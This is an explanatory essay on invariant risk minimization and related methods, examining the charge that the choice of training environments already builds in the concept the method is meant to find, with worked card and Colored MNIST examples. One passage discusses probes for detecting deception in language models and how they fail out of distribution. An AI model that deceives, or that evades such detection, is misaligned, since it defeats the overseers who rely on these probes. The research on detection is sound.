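# Does the choice of training environments presuppose the concept an invariance method is meant to find?

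## Environments, stable features and intended concepts

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as the word "cow" to a photograph. Classifiers often score well on new examples from the source of their training data but fail on examples from elsewhere, because they rely on some regularity that does not hold there. Invariance methods are meant to prevent this. They take data from several sources or conditions and keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. But somebody has to decide what counts as a separate source or condition, and critics hold that this decision already determines which regularities will vary, and so which ones the method will discard.

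### Two rules that fit the same labels

The standard example is about cows and camels. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that recognition systems identify cows correctly in alpine pastures but miss or misclassify them on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a thought experiment on this. A network trains on photos in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand on desert sand. It reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

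Two rules fit those labels, one based on the animal's shape and one on the colour of the ground, but only the shape rule is intended. The ground rule misclassifies the occasional camel on grass, but a large network can memorise these exceptions, so even zero training error does not show which rule the network has learned. The effect is easy to reproduce with Waterbirds, a standard image collection in which 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on this collection that recognised only 10.9% of the waterbirds pictured over land.

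The intended concept is the property that the people who build or evaluate a classifier want it to track, which may differ from the property it has learned to track. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy dataset of stars and moons in which shape, position and the number of white pixels all predict the label. The network learned position. Most people would go by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from the training data.

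An environment is a subset of the data that somebody treats as coming from one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one writer or one year. A partition is the rule that assigns each example to an environment. In the thought experiment, the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cow pictures from the first country show a green pasture, compared with 90% from the second. Suppose, for simplicity, that each country supplies as many camels as cows, and that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A green picture then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, whereas a cow-shaped animal is equally likely to be a cow in both. Shape is therefore a stable feature and background is not, because a stable feature has the same relation to the label in all environments of the given partition.

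Whether a feature is stable depends on how the data are divided into environments. If the same photographs were split at random into two large groups, green would predict "cow" equally well in each, and background would appear as stable as shape. Many datasets are already mixed in a similar way. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used test dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling discards the record of what varied from writer to writer.

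A spurious correlation is one that the classifier should not rely on, like the one between grass and cows. Writers disagree about whether a correlation is spurious because it is not causal, because it is unstable, or because nobody intended the classifier to use it. Some correlations are spurious under all three definitions. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and then predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

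### Causes, effects and interventions

Much of the theory behind invariance methods comes from the study of causation. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

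One might read $X_1$ as the fertiliser on a field, $Y$ as the yield, and $X_2$ as the reading of a scale that weighs the harvest, each as a deviation from its average. The task is to predict $Y$. A non-descendant of $Y$ is a variable that $Y$ does not influence, directly or through other variables. Fertiliser is a non-descendant because it is a direct cause of the yield, whereas the scale reading is an effect of it. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Jamming the scale at a million, for example, replaces the equation for $X_2$ with $X_2 \leftarrow 10^6$. On this account, each environment results from an intervention, and the admissible interventions are those that leave the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged and keep the noise in $Y$ within bounds.

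Suppose the data come from two environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of yield on fertiliser alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives fertiliser a weight of 0.09 and the scale a weight of 0.91 where $\sigma^2 = 10$, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95 where $\sigma^2 = 20$. The scale is a much better predictor than fertiliser, and using it where $\sigma^2 = 10$ cuts the mean squared error from 10 to about 0.9. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores environments and minimises average error on the pooled data, so it relies heavily on the scale. Once the scale jams at a million, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the predictor that uses fertiliser alone is as accurate as before.

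The weights had already shifted between the two training environments, and anyone could see this without knowing which variable was the cause. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical method that predates the 2019 paper, uses the same idea by testing which sets of variables predict the label in the same way in every environment.

### Invariant risk minimization

A photograph has no short list of named variables to test. It has many thousands of correlated pixels, and the causal relations of interest hold between the things in front of the camera. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn suitable features from the data. Write $\Phi$ for a representation, a function that turns the raw input $X$ into the features that the classifier will use. It satisfies the invariance condition if

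$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. Each side is the average label, within one environment, of the examples whose features equal $h$. With a label of 1 for cows and 0 for camels, that average is just the proportion of cows. If $\Phi$ reports the background colour and $h$ is green, the proportion is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, and the condition fails. If $\Phi$ reports the animal's shape, it holds. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives a closely related form, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment: for someone who already knows the features, learning which environment an example came from adds no information about its label.

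A representation that ignores the input altogether also passes, so long as cows are equally common everywhere, and it is useless. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) accordingly combines the condition with a demand for low error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

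Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, $w$ is a classifier that takes the features as input, $w \circ \Phi$ applies $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $R^e$ is the average loss, or risk, in environment $e$. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar{w}$ do better than $w$ on these features in any of the training environments. Among the representations that allow one classifier to be optimal in all of them, IRM seeks the one with the lowest total risk. Without the constraint, the objective is essentially ERM.

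Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, nested inside the main one, and for a neural network that is too hard to solve directly. The version that people run, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

$\Phi$ now outputs the prediction as a score, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The $\nabla$ term is the slope of the risk with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

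The cow pictures show why this works. Suppose $\Phi$ uses only the background and gives every green picture an 85% chance of showing a cow, the average over the two countries. As a score (the logarithm of the odds), that is about 1.73. In the country where 80% of green pictures show cows, this score is too high, so a smaller multiplier would reduce the risk. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope of the risk with respect to the multiplier is about +0.087. In the country where the figure is 90%, a larger multiplier would reduce the risk, and the slope is about −0.087. The slopes are squared so that they don't cancel, and a large $\lambda$ gives the sum of the squares more weight. A well-calibrated score based on shape has the same best multiplier in both countries and incurs no penalty.

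Invariance across the training environments does not guarantee invariance in new ones. For linear data, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that it carries over if the environments are different enough and there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of input variables and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly how many independent features it retains. With ten input variables and a rank of five, the theorem requires more than seven environments. They did not prove a similar result for neural networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

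### Colored MNIST

The best known of those experiments uses a version of the digit collection in which colour takes the place of the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues first labelled each image 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so no rule based on the digit can be right more than 75% of the time. Last, they coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but made the colour disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

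A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training, ten percentage points more than the best classifier that uses the digit instead, and 10% of the time in the test. The table lists these two calculated figures beside the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019.

| Classifier | Training environments (%) | Test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
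| Digit only, best possible (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM behaved much like the colour reader, though its training accuracy was slightly above 85%, presumably because it also memorised some individual images. IRM's accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it came within 6 points of a network that never saw colour. Besides the labels, IRM's training objective used only a tag identifying each image's environment.

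Results since then have been mixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the specialised methods, including IRM. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of IRM, still describes the evidence for its superiority as limited. IRM does much better in controlled conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts of varying strength in text data and found that IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine set-ups once the shortcut reversed.

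### Invariance as evidence about the concept

An evaluator is a person who chooses environments to train a classifier or to test which concept it has learned. Evaluators can't check that a classifier tracks cows by comparing it with a definition of a cow, because nobody has a definition that applies to pixels. Geirhos and colleagues observe that people have strong intuitions about what the intended rule should be able to do, but that for complex problems that rule is mostly impossible to formalise. Accuracy on fresh examples from the same source is little help, since the grass rule also scores well on them.

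Researchers who want to know whether a language model represents something as true, or is being deceptive, face the same problem. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) warns that probes can perform well on familiar data but become unreliable on other kinds of data, apparently because they have learned spurious correlations. The natural response is to test probes across domains. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. A probe trained on one unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on those five types, where guessing would score 0.5, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes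 consistency across domains, which it calls "uniformity", among its requirements for saying that a model has an internal representation of belief.

Lopez-Paz goes further and treats invariance as a sign of truth in general. If one body of text repeats the claim that Berlin is the capital of France often enough, a model trained to predict that text will repeat it too. A person would want to find the claim in newspapers and encyclopedias, and hear it from friends and teachers, before believing it.

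Such a test attracts evaluators because it seems to need no definition of the concept. Arjovsky and colleagues present IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances. They contrast it with techniques such as data augmentation, where the designer states in advance which changes to the input should make no difference. Grunenwald and colleagues note that nobody has to annotate the shortcut either, provided that the partition exposes its variation. The evaluator supplies labels and a record of where each example came from, and comparing environments then appears to be enough to identify the concept.

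## The circularity charge, premise by premise

The record of where each example came from is less neutral than it looks, because somebody decided to divide the data by it. The circularity charge starts from this decision and has five steps:

1. An invariance method keeps the features that are stable under the partition and discards the rest.
2. Which features are stable depends on the partition.
3. A partition serves its purpose only if the intended concept has the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between each rival feature and the label varies.
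4. To choose such a partition with justification, one must already know which features belong to the intended concept.
5. So the method gives no independent evidence about the intended concept.

A rival is any other feature that predicts the label in the training data, as grass predicts cows.

### The mathematical premises

Premise 1 describes what an invariance method does. IRMv1 fits this description only roughly, because it trades stability against accuracy and may keep a slightly unstable feature that predicts well. The argument does not depend on an exact fit.

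Premise 2 follows from the definition of stability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, collect all the representations that are stable across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ into an "invariance set":

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}} = \{\Phi(X) : Y \perp \mathcal{E} \mid \Phi(X)\}.$$

The definition of an invariant feature refers to the environments, so different environments can give a different set of invariant features. Their example is a collection of photographs, each showing a cat or a dog against grass or water and signed by one of two photographers, Irma or Eric. Both training environments have as many cats as dogs, and 90% of the animals in water are cats. Of the pictures Irma signed, 90% show cats in one environment and 10% in the other. An invariance method will therefore reject the signature but accept the background. The same photographs can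 be regrouped into four environments by separating the 90% of pictures in each original environment that match the background pattern (cats in water, dogs on grass) from the 10% that don't. Every animal in water is then a cat in two of the environments and a dog in the other two, so the method rejects the background too.

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, treats it as obvious that the invariant sets of variables depend on the class of environments. With few environments, there are usually many invariant sets. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left several candidate sets, and adding a third reduced them to one.

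### What a partition has to achieve

Premise 3 states what a partition must do for the method to return the intended feature, whether or not anyone can find such a partition. Arjovsky and colleagues mention two ways a partition can fail. One is a random split, which excludes nothing. The other is a split on an arbitrary variable, which produces differences but can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one was looking for.

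Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turned both requirements into formal conditions. Their method takes an extra recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns a partition $\rho(Z)$ from it. Write $X_v$ for the features that the method should keep and $X_s^k$ for the $k$-th spurious feature. The conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

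$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each } k.$$

$H$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains given the variables after the bar. The first condition is that learning the environment must never reduce this uncertainty for someone who knows the right features. The second is that for someone who knows only a spurious feature, learning the environment must reduce it under at least one division. Given some background assumptions, Lin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are enough for their method to select exactly $X_v$. They also proved that both are necessary. If the first fails, the method drops features it should keep, and if the second fails, it admits a spurious one.

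Sorting the Colored MNIST images into environments by label, for instance, violates the first condition. Every image of a 7 in one environment then has the label 1 and every one in the other has the label 0, so the digit's shape looks as unstable as the colour.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves a similar result for lists of named variables. If no environment alters the equation that produces the label, the label's direct causes always form an invariant set. Adding only non-descendants of the label keeps the set invariant, because they give no further information about the label once the direct causes are known. To single out the direct causes as the smallest invariant set, the environments must also differ in ways that break invariance for any set that includes an effect of the label or omits one of its direct causes.

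The fertiliser example shows that these two requirements can fail separately, provided the noise in the yield stays constant. If the fields receive different amounts of fertiliser but one scale weighs every harvest, the best formula for predicting yield from fertiliser and scale reading together is the same everywhere, so the scale reading passes. If the scales differ but the spread of fertiliser is the same everywhere, average yield is also the same everywhere, so a predictor that ignores fertiliser passes.

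When a partition leaves the rivals unchanged, ICP usually gives no answer, whereas IRM can give a wrong one. ICP returns only the variables that belong to all the sets that pass its test. Bühlmann restates its guarantee: if no environment changes the label's equation and the tests are sound, then with a probability the user sets in advance (95%, say), every variable ICP returns is a direct cause. This holds even if the environments do not differ at all. Given a random split, ICP will usually return nothing, because the empty set passes too. IRM, given the same split, behaves like ordinary training and keeps the grass. But both methods need the label's relation to its causes to stay fixed.

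### Why the dispute falls on premise 4

Researchers who work on invariance accept the first three premises and have proved versions of them. Premise 4 is a claim about knowledge, and no theorem about partitions establishes it.

A proof by Lin and colleagues partly supports premise 4. They showed that pooled inputs and labels are not enough to determine which features are invariant, because another process with different invariant features could always have generated the same data. Whoever divides the data into environments must therefore use outside knowledge or assumptions. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that this knowledge must be of the intended concept's own features.

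The advice that Lin and colleagues give on choosing $Z$ shows how much these two claims differ. They ask for some prior knowledge of how $Z$ is connected to the label. $Z$ must be neither a direct cause nor a direct effect of the label, and any connection between them must run through the invariant features. A photographer might believe this about the time of day she took a picture without being able to list the features by which people recognise a cow. A critic will answer that she can't be sure the connection runs through the right features without some idea of which features those are. The conclusion in step 5 follows if the critic is right, but not if a weaker belief about the origin of the data is enough.

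### Three different charges

People who call invariance methods circular may mean that the theory is true by definition, that nobody could recognise a good partition without already knowing the answer, or that evaluators put their own concept into the partition.

The definitional charge is aimed at the theory in the IRM paper. Definition 7 of that paper lays down which interventions are valid, and hence which environments belong to the set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ over which a predictor should be invariant. An intervention $e$ is valid as long as the causal graph stays free of cycles, the variance of $Y$ given its direct causes stays within a finite range, and

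$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)],$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of $Y$. Earlier work on ICP had allowed no change at all to the equation for $Y$. Definition 7 lets the noise vary, which is why the environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ both qualify. Arjovsky and colleagues then state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments if and only if it predicts $Y$ from its direct causes alone.

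Half of this equivalence, the claim that direct causes are invariant, was already in the definition. A field whose soil doubles the effect of fertiliser is not a valid environment under Definition 7, because the soil changes the average yield for a given amount of fertiliser. The definition excludes every field where that average changes, so no field could be a counterexample to the claim. Bühlmann calls the proof of his own version "trivial" and notes that the economist Trygve Haavelmo knew in 1943 that causal variables lead to invariance.

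The other half, from invariance back to causes, is a substantive result, and Patel's theorem shows that it requires further conditions on the environments. The definitional charge also does not apply to the algorithm. IRM does not use Definition 7 when it runs, and a stable feature in real data may or may not be a direct cause.

The evidential charge is premise 4, that nobody can tell a good partition from a bad one without already knowing the answer. Several groups who tried to find partitions automatically describe this difficulty. Liu and colleagues call it a "circular dependency", because they need the varying features to generate environments and the environments to learn which features vary. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe an ideal split for exposing a spurious feature, but concede that finding it requires prior knowledge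 of the feature or of a model that relies on it. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call the problem a "fundamental paradox".

The same difficulty arises in social science. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who holds that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for choosing the subpopulations across which to test a causal claim. He also reports a reply from Robert Nozick, for whom an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. Nozick accepted that nobody can know in advance which transformations are admissible. He thought that scientists work out the facts and the transformations together, and that a discovery about either can lead them to revise the other. On this view, an investigator needs some starting beliefs, which may be partly wrong, but doesn't need to know the final answer in advance.

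The smuggling charge is that, in practice, evaluators have a concept in mind and choose environments that will make the method return it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it involves a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. On that definition, the water in a bird photograph is spurious only because people want the classifier to rely on the bird. If they wanted it to rely on habitat, the bird's own features would be spurious.

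This is close to how researchers in the field talk. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12, or 4%, used a causal definition of spuriousness. The most common complaint, made in 44% of the papers, was that a spurious correlation fails to generalise, but the researchers rarely specified which data it should generalise to. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every possible change. An evaluator has to decide, for example, whether a "natural" change means photographs from another city or from another continent, and some correlations will survive only one of these changes. Lopez-Paz agrees that the choice of environments mostly falls to human operators, who encode their beliefs about the relevant invariances in how they select, alter and synthesise data.

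### How the charges come apart

The definitional charge applies even to an agronomist who randomizes her experiments, though the other two do not. Suppose she measures several soil additives and weighs the harvest on two scales. She draws lots to decide which additive to increase on which field and which scale to recalibrate, and otherwise leaves the crop alone. She has good reason to believe that yield still depends on its causes in the same way, even though she has no idea which additives are causes. Because she drew lots, her preferences did not shape the division into environments. But it is still true by stipulation that the direct causes are invariant across all valid environments.

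Only the evidential charge could apply to the X-ray scans from several hospitals. One can define "hospital" without mentioning the causes of pneumonia, so whether a feature is stable across hospitals is a question of fact. The scans also came already divided by hospital, and nobody chose that division to favour a view of what pneumonia looks like. But doctors at some hospitals may diagnose pneumonia more readily than doctors at others, in which case the signs in the lung would also be unstable across hospitals. Someone who doesn't know which marks on a scan are signs of pneumonia may therefore be unable to tell whether the hospitals form a good partition.

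Smuggling requires only an evaluator who prefers a particular result. Suppose a collection of bird photographs comes with records of camera site, year and photographer, and a biologist could justify splitting it by site because of how her team placed the cameras, without any view on what marks out a waterbird. An evaluator tries splitting by each of the three and keeps the split by site because it makes the classifier rely on the bird. The biologist would have defended the same split, but the evaluator chose it for its result, so she can't offer that result as evidence that the bird was the stable feature. A successful attack on premise 4 would answer the evidential charge but wouldn't solve this evaluator's problem.

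### Unknown invariances

Arjovsky and colleagues claim that IRM discovers invariances that were unknown beforehand. Creager and colleagues write that assignments to environments should "implicitly define" the variation that the algorithm becomes invariant to. If the person who assigned the environments has already defined that variation, there seems to be nothing left to discover.

The two statements are compatible, because a person's choice can determine a result without the person knowing what the result is. A designer who sorts the cow and camel photographs by country has to know the countries, but need not have thought about the background. Her partition determines that the background will fail the test, much as axioms determine their theorems, but she may find this out only by running the method. Similarly, Lopez-Paz takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen the idea that isolating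 the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to fixing the transformations that leave it unchanged, but a person may know one side of this equivalence and not the other. To reach step 5, critics have to show not only that the partition determines the result, but also that nobody could have had a good reason to choose that partition without already knowing the result.

Colored MNIST can't settle whether premise 4 is true. IRM needed no description of the shortcut, but the people who made the environment tags had one because they had added the colour themselves. A test of the premise would need someone without such a description to partition real data using only the records that come with it. Creager and colleagues observe that such records are often plentiful, for instance the device, hospital or department behind a medical image, but that it remains unclear how best to turn them into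 environments.

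## One dataset, two partitions, two stable features

Colored MNIST comes with a single partition, so it can't show how much of IRM's result depends on the images and how much on the environment tags. Lin and colleagues separated these influences with an example of two processes that produce identical pooled data, although the stable feature is the digit's shape in one and its colour in the other.

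### Ten thousand cards

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 cards. Each card is green or red and shows a digit that is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Its label is the number of the bin it lies in, 0 or 1. The digit's shape matches the label when a low digit lies in bin 0 or a high digit in bin 1. The colour matches when a green card lies in bin 0 or a red card in bin 1. Both features match on 6,375 cards, only the shape on 1,125, only the colour on 2,125, and neither on 375. Within each of these groups, the two labels are as close to equally common as an odd total allows.

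Shape is therefore right on 7,500 cards (75%) and colour on 8,500 (85%). When the two features indicate the same bin, they are right on 6,375 of 6,750 cards. When they indicate different bins, colour is right on 2,125 of 3,250 cards (65%), so ERM classifies by colour.

In the first process, a machine reads the digit's shape and drops the card into a bin, choosing the wrong one 25% of the time. A clerk then adds a green or red sticker to show which bin the card is in. Clerks in one office use the wrong colour on 20% of cards, and clerks in another office on 10%. These are the colour error rates of the two Colored MNIST training environments.

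In the second process, the blank cards are already green or red. A machine sorts them into bins by colour, with an error rate of 15%. A clerk then stamps a low or high digit on each card to show its bin, but stamps the wrong kind on 20% of cards in one office and 30% in the other.

If the two offices handle equal numbers of cards, the clerks' average error rate is 15% in the first process and 25% in the second. In both processes, shape is wrong on 25% of the cards and colour on 15%, and the two kinds of error are independent. Both features are therefore right on 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the cards under either process, and each of the other three groups is also the same size under both. Someone who received all the cards in one box could not tell which process produced them.

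### Partitions A and B

Now suppose each card also has a tag naming its office. The first process then gives partition A, and the second gives partition B.

| Cards on which | All cards | A, office 1 | A, office 2 | B, office 1 | B, office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features match | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| only shape matches | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| only colour matches | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
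| neither matches | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shape matches | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Colour matches | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

In every row of counts, the two columns for A add up to the figure for all cards, and so do the two columns for B. Both partitions contain the same cards, with the same digits, colours and labels, and differ only in how they group them.

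Under A, a card with a high digit is in bin 1 with probability 0.75 in both offices, while a red card is in bin 1 with probability 0.8 in one office and 0.9 in the other, so shape is the stable feature. Under B, a red card is in bin 1 with probability 0.85 in both offices, while a card with a high digit is in bin 1 with probability 0.8 in one office and 0.7 in the other, so colour is the stable feature.

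The two features together fail the test under either partition. Under A, a red card with a high digit is in bin 1 with probability 92.3% (3,000/3,250) in the first office and 96.4% (3,375/3,500) in the second. Under B, the probabilities are 95.8% and 93.0%.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, proved that more complicated predictors don't pass either. They studied environments of this kind, in which one feature has the same error rate everywhere and the other does not, and checked all 15 non-empty sets of shape-and-colour combinations. With any two distinct environments, only two predictors pass. One uses the stable feature alone, and the other ignores the input and is right half the time. IRM picks the one with the lower risk, so it classifies by shape under A, getting 75% of the cards right, and by colour under B, getting 85%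 right. Lin and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained networks on digit images made by each process.

The IRMv1 penalty likewise falls on a different feature under each partition. Under A, a score based on colour has slopes of about +0.087 and −0.087 in the two offices, the same as the background score for the cow pictures, while a calibrated score based on shape has slopes of zero. Under B, the colour score has slopes of zero and the shape score has slopes of about −0.055 and +0.055. If IRMv1 chooses between only these two scores, it selects shape under A only when $\lambda$ is above about 19, because colour is the better predictor on the pooled cards. Under B, it selects colour at any $\lambda$.

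IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the score would reduce the risk, a weaker condition than exact IRM's. Kamath and colleagues showed that, with squared-error loss, if the stable feature is wrong on fewer than 14.64% of examples, some mixtures of the two features also pass this test. In one of their cases, the stable feature is wrong 10% of the time, and its rival is wrong 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. IRMv1 then selects a mixture that relies on the rival even more than ERM does. Partition A avoids this problem by a wide margin, but B avoids it only narrowly, because its stable feature, colour, is wrong on 15% of the cards.

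The exact counts in the table are also idealised. In random samples of 5,000, rates like these typically vary by about half a percentage point. That is small compared with the ten-point gap between offices, and a statistical test of the kind ICP uses would allow for it, but a method that requires exact equality would not. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in a three-environment example by up to half a point to imitate sampling noise, only the predictor that ignores the input satisfied the exact form of the condition behind IRMv1.

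### Drawing the partitions by hand

Someone with an untagged box of cards could make either partition herself. To make A, she randomly assigns each card to one of two piles. A card goes into the first pile with probability 8/17 (about 47%) if its colour matches its label, and 2/3 if it doesn't. On average, this reproduces the two columns for A. These probabilities don't depend on shape, and shape errors are independent of colour errors, so shape still matches the label on 75% of the cards in each pile.

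To make B, she uses different probabilities. A card goes into the first pile with probability 8/15 (about 53%) if its shape matches its label, and with probability 2/5 if it doesn't.

To use the first coin, she has to compare the colour of every card with its label, but she doesn't have to look at the digits. The method then discards colour. To use the second coin, she has to check every digit instead of the colours. She can therefore get either answer from the same box by choosing which coin to use. In both cases she picks out a feature and arranges for it to vary, so she learns nothing new when the method rejects that feature.

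She can also flip both coins for each card and sort the cards into four piles, which average 2,500 cards each. Shape matches on 80% of the cards in two of the piles and 70% in the other two. Colour matches on 80% or 90%, and each combination of rates occurs in one pile. Neither feature is now stable, and only the predictor that ignores the input remains invariant. Accordingly, the cases that Lin and colleagues list as breaking the first of their two conditions include partitions that can depend freely on inputs and labels.

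The office tags can produce the same tables as the hand-made piles without anyone choosing a feature to discard. In the first process, colour varies between the environments because one office has more careless clerks. An archivist who notes the office on each card does not need to compare stickers with bins, or even know that stickers matter. Whether somebody chose a feature to discard therefore depends on how the partition was made, and we cannot tell from the counts.

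### The impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label, and their first theorem generalises the example. According to the theorem, if a process with invariant features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$ produces a distribution of inputs and labels, some other process produces exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one member of $X_s$. Pooled data therefore never identify the invariant features. Collecting more cards would not help, because the two processes match across the whole distribution, not just in a sample of 10,000.

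The idea of the proof is to generate the same variables in a different order. Any joint distribution can be factorised in either of these ways:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

The left side describes the original process, which draws the invariant feature, then the label, then the spurious feature. The right side draws the spurious feature first, then the label from it, then the original invariant feature. Lin and colleagues turn the right side into an actual process by transforming fresh random noise at each step so that each variable has the required conditional distribution.

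For the cards, the reversed process first picks green or red with a fair coin. It then makes the label match the colour with probability 0.85 and, independently, makes the shape match the label with probability 0.75. This gives the original box of cards, but colour now causes the label. Two environments of equal size can differ in the last step, provided that their match rates average 75%. Lin and colleagues chose 80% and 70%, but 90% and 60% would give the same pooled data. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges one of them for the spurious features and leaves the others in place.

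*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, which are structures of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. In its simplest case, the stable part of the graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both parts disagree with the label 20% of the time, and exchanging them leaves the distribution unchanged. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore return the same answer whichever part is stable, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

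To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues assume that either the stable part or the spurious part is consistently more strongly related to the label than the other. This does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. Colour is a better predictor than shape in all four columns of the table above, so both processes satisfy the assumption, yet their pooled data are identical. If Chen and colleagues' method is guaranteed to find the stable part, another premise must rule out one of the two processes. Their theorem does include another premise, about how a helper model divides the training data.

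### What the tags add

In the card example, the office tags determine whether shape or colour is the stable feature, because A and B differ only in those tags. This makes the second premise of the circularity charge as strong as it could be. Changing the partition can swap the stable feature and the discarded one, rather than just add or remove a doubtful feature, while every record stays the same.

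Tags from two offices with equally careless clerks, however, would help no more than a random split. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, for a linear model in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If the shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. If the shifts differ enough in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the difference between environments, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20%, about what guessing would achieve, to 100%.

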